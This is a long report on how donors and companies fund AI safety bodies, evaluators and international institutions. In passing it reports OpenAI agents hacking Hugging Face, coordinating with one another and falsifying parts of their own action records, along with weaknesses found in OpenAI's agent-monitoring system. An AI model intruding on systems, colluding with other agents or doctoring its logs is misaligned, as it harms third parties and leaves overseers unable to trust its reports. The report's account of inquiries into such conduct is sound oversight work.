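The fund's clearest results are tests that other people can use. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, from a team at the nonprofit SecureBio. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, it addresses whether an AI model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. The fund also supported tests on bacterial threats.

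The Frontier Model Forum earlier invited researchers to register their interest in future funding rounds. It now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. The second round took more than $5 million. Unless the fund held well over $10 million, that left less than $5 million for the first round, administration and future spending.

The $10 million fund was too small to change how four such rich companies work. Even if they had split the whole amount equally, each would have paid only $2.5 million. Manifund reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences now also back the UK government's Alignment Project, a larger pooled fund.

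The eight donors knew that Meridian was a small nonprofit with other projects and no guaranteed income. In 2023, they could have protected themselves at almost no cost with an agreement that named a second neutral administrator or required the philanthropic donors to approve any transfer. If they had such an agreement, it didn't keep the fund from passing to the industry.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

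The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue in 2023. Yao and Zhang are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so China was represented among the organisers from the start. The meetings are small enough for senior scientists to argue over a joint statement, which they publish at the end. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists these statements.

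| Meeting | Main message |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Scientists called for global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Developers should not cross certain "red lines" |
| Venice, 2024 | AI safety is a global public good |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Countries should cooperate against the risk that AI systems escape human intentions |

The Beijing red lines rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their developers. In Venice, the scientists discussed how governments could enforce such limits. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a plan under which developers would have to show their own national authorities that a system wouldn't cross the lines. Countries could refuse to let a company sell in their markets unless it met global standards. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* entry in AGORA,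 a database of AI policies, adds that the scientists wanted independent audits and preparation for emergencies.

The statements became more practical, at least between Beijing and Venice. A rule against deception is useless until someone can test for it, and a foreign government has little reason to trust a test it can't check. The scientists therefore asked for research on verification, meaning ways to confirm that a developer or country is keeping its promises. A few statements since 2023 is a respectable pace, given that American and Soviet scientists needed years of meetings to agree on the dangers of missile defence.

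The Packard Foundation is the main donor with published figures. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two 12-month grants to the nonprofit behind the meetings, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The 2026 grant is for core support, which can pay for the staff who keep the scientists in touch between meetings. After adjusting for inflation, even the 2025 grant was smaller than the budget the American branch of Pugwash sought for 1963.

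Packard has funded several of these bodies. It also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund and is a founding member of Humanity AI, which supports the Partnership on AI. A foundation with several such ties can give a new institution useful introductions to others. But it can also make support look broader than it is, if each body counts the foundation as a separate backer.

There is little evidence that the dialogues have changed policy. The database classes the Venice statement as "enacted", but this only means that the group adopted its own text. No government is publicly known to have passed a law because of the red lines. If one did adopt something similar, the idea might have come from other scientists or its own officials.

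The attendance is better evidence, but only that the meetings can bring together well-known scientists from both countries. They signed common positions in Oxford and Beijing, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, joined Yao in Shanghai in 2025. These scientists could be useful to their governments if official talks broke down. They would probably be less useful in changing what AI companies do, because the companies don't negotiate the statements and a scientist's signature doesn't commit an employer to anything.

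### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Stuart Russell also helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which is open to many more people. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, Hinton gave a keynote, and a panel that included Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, discussed existential risk and who should decide whether an AI system is safe.

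The second conference was held at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris on 24–26 February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. It called the conference the year's most important meeting on AI governance, though only the first few months of the year had passed. The attendance shows that a new association can attract researchers from an unusually wide range of countries.

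Its total membership is harder to establish. Summify's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASAI)* gives several thousand members and over 120 affiliated organisations, but it is an automated summary of a video, so these totals could easily be wrong. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has confirmed that it is an affiliate.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, has recommended two general support grants to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), totaling $3.8 million. One was for $1.85 million (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and the other for $1.95 million (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026).

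Nobody has published the association's full budget, so the share that comes from this donor is unknown, but losing the donor would probably hurt. If each grant was meant to last about a year and the association has 4,000 members, it would have to charge each member $475 a year to replace the donor's $1.9 million. Many students and researchers in poorer countries couldn't pay that. The 120 affiliates could instead split the bill, at nearly $16,000 each per year.

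The donor's politics may matter as much as its share of the funding. Companies that opposed a pause could see the association as an extension of the campaign for one, even if the institute never interferes. Cyrus Eaton's politics caused the Pugwash scientists similar trouble. The risk is smaller for the association because, unlike them, it doesn't need to carry private messages between governments. But if it wanted to mediate between companies, it would be wise to find a second large donor with different views.

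### Money, control and results

| Body | Known money | Who controls it | Best evidence of a result | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | $9.0m revenue in 2024 | Board split equally between companies and nonprofits | 18 organisations described using its media framework | Whether they would have acted differently without it |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m since 2023 | The companies' association, since 2025 | Finished tests for dangerous biological abilities | Whether the tests changed a company's decisions |
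| International Dialogues | $450,000 from Packard over two years | The scientists who write the statements, with a nonprofit organiser | Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines | Whether any government acted on them |
| International Association | $3.8m from one donor | Its own leadership | More than 800 people at a conference | Whether it influenced research or policy |

The Partnership has by far the most money of the four and the longest record. It spent about $52 million from 2017 to 2024, a third of what Coefficient has now promised to Resolution. With that money it kept competing companies and some of their critics in the same organisation for years. Whether the companies behaved better as a result is unknown. Comparing members with other companies wouldn't settle it, because careful companies may be more likely to join.

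The AI Safety Fund's results would be the easiest to measure. Companies publish safety documents for many of their new models, so a researcher could count how many used the virology test and check whether a bad score led to stronger safeguards. The dialogues' results would be much harder to measure, because the people who know whether a conversation influenced a minister often can't talk about it. A serious study might also cost more than the $150,000 that Packard gave the dialogues in 2026. The Partnership could more easily afford a study, and its foundation donors could require one as a condition of their next grant.

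## Why is it hard to get universities, companies and governments to work together?

Much of the difficulty is that universities, companies and governments have different reasons to share or withhold information. Professors need to publish what they find, companies want to stop rivals from learning how they train their models, and officials have to explain whose money they accepted. Donors can pay for researchers and computers, but a grant doesn't entitle anyone to see a company's records.

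### Universities and AI companies

Universities can't match what AI companies pay. OpenAI paid one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a nonprofit, according to its tax return. Donors can narrow the gap by adding to professors' salaries or paying for a semester's leave. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for enough money to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. But when the grantee is an independent nonprofit, it becomes another employer competing with universities. FAR AI, for example, secured over $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

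Computing power is also expensive. Three investigators studying the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days to analyse the data. The AI Safety Fund's average grant for a whole research project was only slightly larger. OpenAI let the investigators use the models for free, but few university groups can count on such an offer, and any that accept one depend on the company they are studying.

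Anyone can pay to use a released model, but testing an unreleased one requires the company's permission. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual restrictions. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

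Many American universities would refuse those terms. Students need to publish to earn their degrees, and US export rules treat university research more leniently if the researchers are free to publish it. A common compromise gives the company 30 to 90 days to check a paper for confidential information before publication, without letting it block the findings. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a 90-day delay can make a result out of date.

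When outsiders test a company's AI model, negotiating the contract can take longer than running the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on protected hardware. The protection added less than 5% to the computing cost, and the main expense was the staff time needed to agree on legal terms and review code. The partners published their method but not the model's score.

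Donors could pay lawyers to write a standard contract that universities and companies accept in advance. Biologists have had one for sharing cells and other materials since 1995, when the US National Institutes of Health published it. Two institutions that have signed up can exchange a sample under a short letter instead of negotiating a new contract. An AI version would be harder to write, because a company risks more by sharing an unreleased model than a laboratory usually does by sending a sample. But it could at least settle routine questions, such as how long the company has to review a paper.

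Universities also charge overhead, a percentage added to a grant to pay for buildings, administration and other shared costs. Many large American research universities charge the federal government more than 50%. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI security, limits overhead to 10% of direct research costs, according to its *Request for Proposals*. On a project with $500,000 in direct costs, the university would receive $50,000 for overhead, compared with $275,000 at a rate of 55%. It would have to find the other $225,000 elsewhere or turn down the grant. A low cap puts more of the donor's money into research, but a donor who needs several universities to join quickly might do better to pay their usual rates.

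### What rival companies may agree on

A company that explains why its model is dangerous may reveal how it built the model. It may also fear losing customers if it admits a problem that its competitors are keeping quiet about. Companies also fear that outside evaluators could pass secrets to a rival, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

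Companies that work together also risk breaking competition law. US law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, whatever their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. European law is broadly similar and can allow an agreement that restricts competition if consumers get a fair share of the gains. No court has applied these rules to an agreement about AI safety, so the table gives only the likely treatment under US law.

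| Subject of the agreement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Prices, wages or who serves which customers | Illegal |
| Shared methods for testing dangerous abilities | Usually lawful if each company decides for itself what to do with the results |
| Technical warnings about attacks and weaknesses | Usually lawful |
| Joint safety research | Usually lawful |
| Delaying releases or limiting the size of training runs | Risky without a law that allows it |
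| Asking the government to regulate everyone | Lawful |

An agreement that limits competition can be illegal even if it serves a good cause. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court wouldn't accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to slow down could face the same objection. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, CNBC reported. Anthropic can legally slow down by itself, but an agreement with OpenAI to do so would be much riskier.

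Regulators have some reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American car makers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as a way to delay installing it. The companies settled without admitting this. Their agreement looked like cooperation for cleaner air, but it also removed each company's fear that a rival would install a better device first.

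Companies face less antitrust risk when they cooperate on research. A US law from 1984, later extended, requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research project before ruling it illegal. If the companies notify the government of the project, anyone who later wins an antitrust case over it can recover only the actual damages, instead of three times that amount. Before acting, companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge their plan. A donor could pay for the legal work, or for a neutral body that collects sensitive information from each company and gives the others only what they need to fix a shared problem.

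### A prize for inspecting competitors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize is for getting frontier AI companies to inspect one another for security risks that arise before a model's release, such as leaks or a model escaping from its test environment. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. The prize will therefore reach $20 million only if others contribute $10 million.

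The prize was still on offer in mid-November 2026, and nobody is publicly known to have claimed it. According to Manifund, it has no deadline or formal application, but would-be organisers can ask whether their plan is eligible. They can also seek a grant to prepare an inspection. The grant matters because the prize pays only after success, and a small nonprofit may not be able to afford months of negotiation with no guarantee of being paid.

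A rival company's engineers know what a serious security weakness looks like, perhaps better than any independent inspector. But they also know which secrets of the company they are inspecting would be useful to their own. The supervisor could reduce this risk by deciding what the engineers see and checking what they take away. To comply with competition law, the engineers would also need to avoid discussing subjects such as prices and release dates.

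Since shortly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear power companies have sent staff to help inspect one another's plants through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Most had local monopolies then, so the visiting inspectors didn't usually work for a competitor. The companies also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI companies may have had a similar fear since the attack on Hugging Face, but they compete directly for customers and staff.

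A prize of twenty million dollars won't change the plans of a company like Anthropic, which is worth more than a trillion dollars. It is more likely to attract someone who can organise an inspection, but that person still has to persuade two companies to take part.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI itself asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

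On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and the two groups agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the agents' test had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators published their answers on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the subjects they had agreed to leave out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much the agents damaged security and whether the company's planned fixes were good enough. The inquiry also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Anyone who wanted to know whether the behaviour would recur therefore had to rely mainly on OpenAI.

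OpenAI originally offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received 1,196 records, selected by a simple search for agents that had communicated with one another. They had already seen some of these records. They revised their account substantially each time. If OpenAI had kept to its original offer, the public would have received a much weaker report and might not have known it was weaker.

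METR has described what a thorough inquiry would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two main models, and not the one behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records | About 1,300, most of them missing small parts |
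| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Experiments that remove some training data to see what changes | None |

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI assured them that the records were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. But some of the agents had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found only small, obvious examples and couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

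They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They found no case of it lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. They say they couldn't have done the work in the time they had without AI help. An independent inquiry would be stronger if it could use a different company's model, though OpenAI might not want a competitor's system reading its records.

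### Who paid the investigators

OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, was working under contract to METR, according to Wijk and colleagues.

Philanthropists fund both Redwood and METR. Coefficient awarded Redwood $36.6 million before the attack. In September 2026, it announced a larger grant of more than $70 million, citing Greenblatt's part in the investigation as an example of Redwood's work. That grant is for expansion, so it didn't pay for the investigation. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $775,000 of Tallinn's money for METR and listed a further $1.4 million, apparently as a matching pledge.

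TNW reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended this use of philanthropy to Ben Smith, arguing that government moves too slowly and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. With donor money, the investigators didn't need a fee, but the money couldn't give them the right to open a database.

OpenAI could also redact any private information from the report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators stated at the top of the report that no unmarked redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. One marked redaction covered how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Those details may be a trade secret, but they could also help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

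A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The agency has the legal power to demand evidence. It lets aircraft makers help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but doesn't let them help write the conclusions. Donors could fund investigators with similar skills, but only a legislature could give them the agency's legal powers.

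METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers found several weaknesses, which OpenAI told them it had fixed, but they didn't verify this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had deeper access than in the Hugging Face inquiry, but the terms were stricter because they couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

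### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic and give them access similar to that of employees. Altman quickly matched the promise. The arrangements since then have varied widely.

Anthropic chose Accenture, the consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic had already set up a joint business group in 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an AI company's embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with that company. Their argument seems right, since Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee if it annoyed Anthropic.

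On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic softened its position during the talks, which suggests these terms are negotiable when an evaluator's reputation is useful to the company.

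In October, early in the work at OpenAI, the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an employee who saw these colleagues dismissed might hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the agreements as voluntary and worthwhile, but points out that none of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

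| Company | Evaluator | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Broad review of risks, incidents and practices | No access to model design or customer data |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of a chapter on biological and chemical weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Weaker access and publication rights than METR's |
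| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a wider review of monitoring isn't settled |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

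Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has some useful protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

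Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. Donors who fund those nonprofits could agree on minimum terms that every evaluator must get before starting work. METR has proposed some, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. If the largest donors all insisted on these terms, a company couldn't simply choose the nonprofit that demanded the least. But it could hire a consulting firm instead, so donors would have to decide whether they preferred a restricted evaluation by a nonprofit or none.

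Better access wouldn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results apply outside the test settings. An evaluator with complete freedom to publish could still be wrong about how a model will behave in use.

### The Alignment Project

Governments can avoid some of these arguments by paying for research that doesn't need a company's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds outside researchers who work on keeping AI systems under human control. It has received more than £27 million from government, philanthropy and companies such as OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, but nobody has published a full breakdown of the contributions.

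Backers contribute money or computing power, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit that runs research funds for donors, handles the administration. The institute publishes a list of problems it wants studied. Researchers send in a short proposal, and those who pass the first stage write a full one. The institute's staff and outside experts choose the winners. Grants are typically £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also get computing power and advice from the institute. In February 2026 the British government announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries.

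OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. It said the money wouldn't influence the selection process and would pay for more of the projects the institute had already vetted. This arrangement is sensible because OpenAI gave the money after researchers had applied, so it couldn't have shaped that round's questions. A later round would be a better test of whether its funding influences the research. The institute also needs OpenAI's cooperation to examine the company's models, which could make officials reluctant to annoy it even if it never asks for a favour.

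Publishing each backer's contribution would cost almost nothing and let outsiders see whether the fund depended on one company. Philanthropic donors could make publication a condition of giving. They could also pay for an outside audit of a sample of the institute's decisions, including rejections.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, the government agency that funds much of the country's university research, offered up to $20 million for work on safe machine learning. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) and Good Ventures contributed to the funding. That October the agency announced $10.9 million in grants.

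| | Alignment Project | National Science Foundation programme |
|---|---|---|
| Private contributors | Companies and philanthropies | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Who sets the questions | The AI Security Institute | The agency, in partnership with its donors |
| Who chooses projects | The institute, with outside experts | The agency, after review by outside scientists |
| Who can apply | Researchers in many countries | Mainly American universities and nonprofits |

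Open Philanthropy gave up a great deal of control by working through the National Science Foundation (NSF), because the reviewers were scientists who might not share its concern about catastrophe. But the partnership brought AI safety to the attention of university researchers who would never have applied to a private funder, and an NSF award helps an academic career more than one from an unfamiliar donor. Open Philanthropy still had a say in the subject of the research, and tobacco companies steered their research council through the same kind of choice.

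The agency also normally pays universities their full overhead rates. At a 55% rate, a $1 million grant leaves about $645,000 for direct research costs, compared with about $909,000 at a private funder's 10%. A donor who joins a government programme may therefore get less research per dollar, but universities are much happier to take part.

### Elections, procurement and private influence

A new government can change a programme's purpose or close it. Britain's AI Safety Institute opened under a Conservative government in 2023 and survived Labour's victory in 2024, but Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. That year the Trump administration also dropped "Safety" from the American institute's name and proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the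 government to test frontier models for cyber abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. It warns that the agencies responsible for this kind of testing are small and need to grow quickly.

Donors can protect the private share of researchers' funding from being cancelled by a minister if they pay for several years in advance through an outside charity. But donors can also unintentionally make it harder for a government to keep staff. Geoffrey Irving, whose team ran the Alignment Project, left the AI Security Institute to start Resolution, which Coefficient funds. The institute had to replace him, though Resolution may well do more good than he could have done in government. Berger himself has pointed out that the British and American institutes struggle to keep staff.

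Procurement rules slow governments down when they want to hire outsiders. An agency usually has to advertise a large contract and compare bids against published criteria, which can take months. In the United States, a group that helped write the specification may be barred from bidding because it would have an unfair advantage. This is a problem for testing frontier models because only a handful of groups know how to do it, and those best able to advise the government on a test are often the ones it would want to run it. A donor could pay one group to help design the test, leaving the others free to bid.

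Officials can't always accept a donor's help. American agencies generally need permission from Congress to add private money to their budgets, and they can rarely use unpaid staff. The National Science Foundation has legal authority to accept donations, which made its partnership with Open Philanthropy possible. These rules exist partly because a private donor who funds a government office might expect something in return.

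A donor can ease that suspicion by giving before anyone knows who will apply, staying out of the selection and publishing the agreement. Having several donors with different interests would also help. Too many conditions could put donors off, but a government that accepted money on vague terms would give the next minister an easy reason to cancel the programme.

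## Should donors create an international AI institution before governments do?

In September 2024, Harris and Deb proposed that one or more philanthropists pay for an Interim International AI Institution, which would start work at once instead of waiting for governments to agree on one. By contrast, the British government had to build the Alignment Project before donors could add money to it. No donor is publicly known to have funded the proposed institution. Governments have since set up bodies of their own, but these leave much of the proposed work undone.

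### An institution for three years

The institution's first job would be to help any legislature or regulator, anywhere, that was writing rules for AI. It would provide legal and technical advice, translation and legislative strategy, and try to make different countries' rules compatible. It would also prepare things no country had asked for yet. For example, it would develop and test a licensing standard for AI systems so that the standard was ready for the first government to require licences.

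Its second job would be to get standards bodies to work together. Harris and Deb give the example of watermarking, putting a hidden mark in AI-made material so that people can identify it. Several Chinese efforts and an industry coalition led by Adobe were working on this separately. The institution would also coordinate research on public problems such as climate change and health, and offer free courses on AI.

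Harris and Deb want 50 to 60 experts working full-time in one place for three years, and estimate the cost at "tens of millions" of dollars. With 55 staff, $30 million would allow about $182,000 per person per year, including travel and meetings, and $60 million would allow about $364,000. The upper figure is plausible, although AI companies would pay many engineers more.

The budget wouldn't cover everything on the list. Harris and Deb also want a global version of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power. A US government task force estimated in 2023 that the American programme alone would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Tens of millions of dollars could pay for planning a global version, but not for the computers.

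The paper gives little detail about who would be in charge. It calls for checks on the funders' power and advice from civil society, but it doesn't describe a board, a voting rule or a way to choose the director.

Harris and Deb call the institution "interim" because they accept that it would need a democratic mandate to succeed in the long run. Within three years, the donors could give it to the United Nations through the foundation and fund that handle Ted Turner's money. UN leaders would have to agree, and the paper doesn't say what would happen if they refused, though it does allow for the institution to become an independent organisation.

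The two main precedents, Turner's gift to the UN and the Gates Foundation's support for the World Health Organization, show that the UN system can absorb very large private gifts. The Gates Foundation gave the WHO $531 million in 2018–2019, second only to the $893 million from the United States. But governments had created both organisations decades earlier, so neither case shows that donors can found an institution and hand it over.

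Money was a bigger obstacle in 2024 than it is now. Harris and Deb estimated that US private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. A $50 million institution would have used about half of that governance and policy funding. In 2026, the same institution would cost less than a third of Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

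Deb was working for Omidyar Network when he and Harris concluded that philanthropy might be the only possible funder. Foundations tend to welcome this conclusion, but governments soon showed that it was wrong for at least some of the work.

### Two proposals from 2023

Another group had made a more modest proposal the year before. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a scientific panel inspired by the climate panel. Its authors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI companies Anthropic and Inflection.

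Their panel would assess what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what risks they pose. It would start with fact-finding only and avoid acquiring any power to regulate. It would also protect intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. Harris and Deb's institution would go much further by helping governments write the rules.

Company heads had an obvious interest in a body that couldn't regulate them, but its lack of regulatory power is weak evidence of bad faith, because the climate panel can't regulate anyone either. A more practical problem is that the proposal called for a stable funding base and "complete analytic independence" but left the source of the money for further discussion.

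Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and were fairly doubtful about all of them. Several of the group worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and most of the others worked for universities.

| Model | Main work | Existing body it resembles | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | The climate panel | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
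| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Setting standards, helping countries apply them and perhaps checking that they do | The International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards take years, and countries may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buying or building advanced AI and sharing it | Gavi | It could spread dangerous technology, and access alone may not help poor countries |
| AI Safety Project | Safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access to their models, and it could draw safety researchers away from them |

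Suleyman and colleagues' panel is a version of the commission. Harris and Deb's institution combines the easier parts of the governance organisation with some of the collaborative's work, so its small staff would face two sets of obstacles.

### Which functions need a government?

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international body might perform. They don't sort these functions by how much legal power each requires, but their examples suggest what a body with no legal power could do.

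| Function | What a donor-funded body could do | What only a state can add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Pay for it | A legal duty on companies to give access |
| Agreement on opportunities and risks | Bring scientists together and publish | Official standing for the result |
| Developing frontier AI | Very little, because of the cost | Public money on a huge scale |
| Wider access to AI | Buy access and train users | National infrastructure and export permits |
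| Safety standards | Draft voluntary ones | Legal force |
| Help with applying standards | Advise governments that ask | An official to act on the advice |
| Checking compliance | Inspect with permission | Inspection without permission |
| Controlling chips and other inputs | Design the controls | The controls themselves |

Most of Harris and Deb's list is on the easier side of this divide, since anyone can draft a licence or advise a regulator. But they also want AI companies to reserve some computing capacity for university researchers, and only a law could make the companies do so.

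A voluntary standard can still become powerful if states attach consequences to it. Ho and colleagues point out that countries refuse flights from places that lack certification from the civil aviation organisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes barring countries from importing advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their rules for frontier AI. A donor could pay people to write the certification test, but governments would have to enforce the import ban.

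Countries may also adopt a standard because they find it useful. That may be part of why many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, follow its standards. But they are also under pressure, because the task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls and banks avoid those countries. A new donor-funded institution could not apply comparable pressure.

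### What exists in late 2026

| Body | Who pays | Mandate | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government, which provides the secretariat; no published total | Assess evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI | Two full editions published |
| UN scientific panel | The UN supplies the secretariat; no published total | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | Preliminary report published; first comprehensive one due in 2027 |
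| Network of government AI institutes | Each government pays for its own institute | Compare and improve methods of testing AI | Still an arrangement between national bodies |
| Current AI | France, foundations and companies, with over $400m committed | Fund and build open AI for public use | First $3.2m in grants made |

Governments agreed to create the International AI Safety Report at a British summit in November 2023. Its writers published an interim version in May 2024, four months before Harris and Deb described governments as too slow. This suggests that governments can move quickly when they are creating something that has no power over them.

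The UN panel took longer. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, eleven months after Harris and Deb's paper, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. No more than two members can share a nationality, and all members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. UN staff support the panel but don't direct its scientific work, and nobody at the UN has to approve its findings. This gives the scientists more freedom than the climate panel's authors have, but governments haven't endorsed the findings, so they can ignore them more easily.

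The panel's members chose Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. His dual role should help the panel and the report avoid duplicating work, but a government that distrusts him now has a reason to doubt both.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities, according to the United Nations (2026). The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) highlighted the panel's finding that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. The panel presented its work that month in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings. The dialogue is open to every country but can't make rules. Its second session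 is due in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the institute that Bengio founded.

The network of government AI institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. China isn't a member. In December 2025 the network followed its British and American members in dropping "safety" from its name. Its members do useful technical work by testing models together and comparing results, but each institute depends on its own government for money and access.

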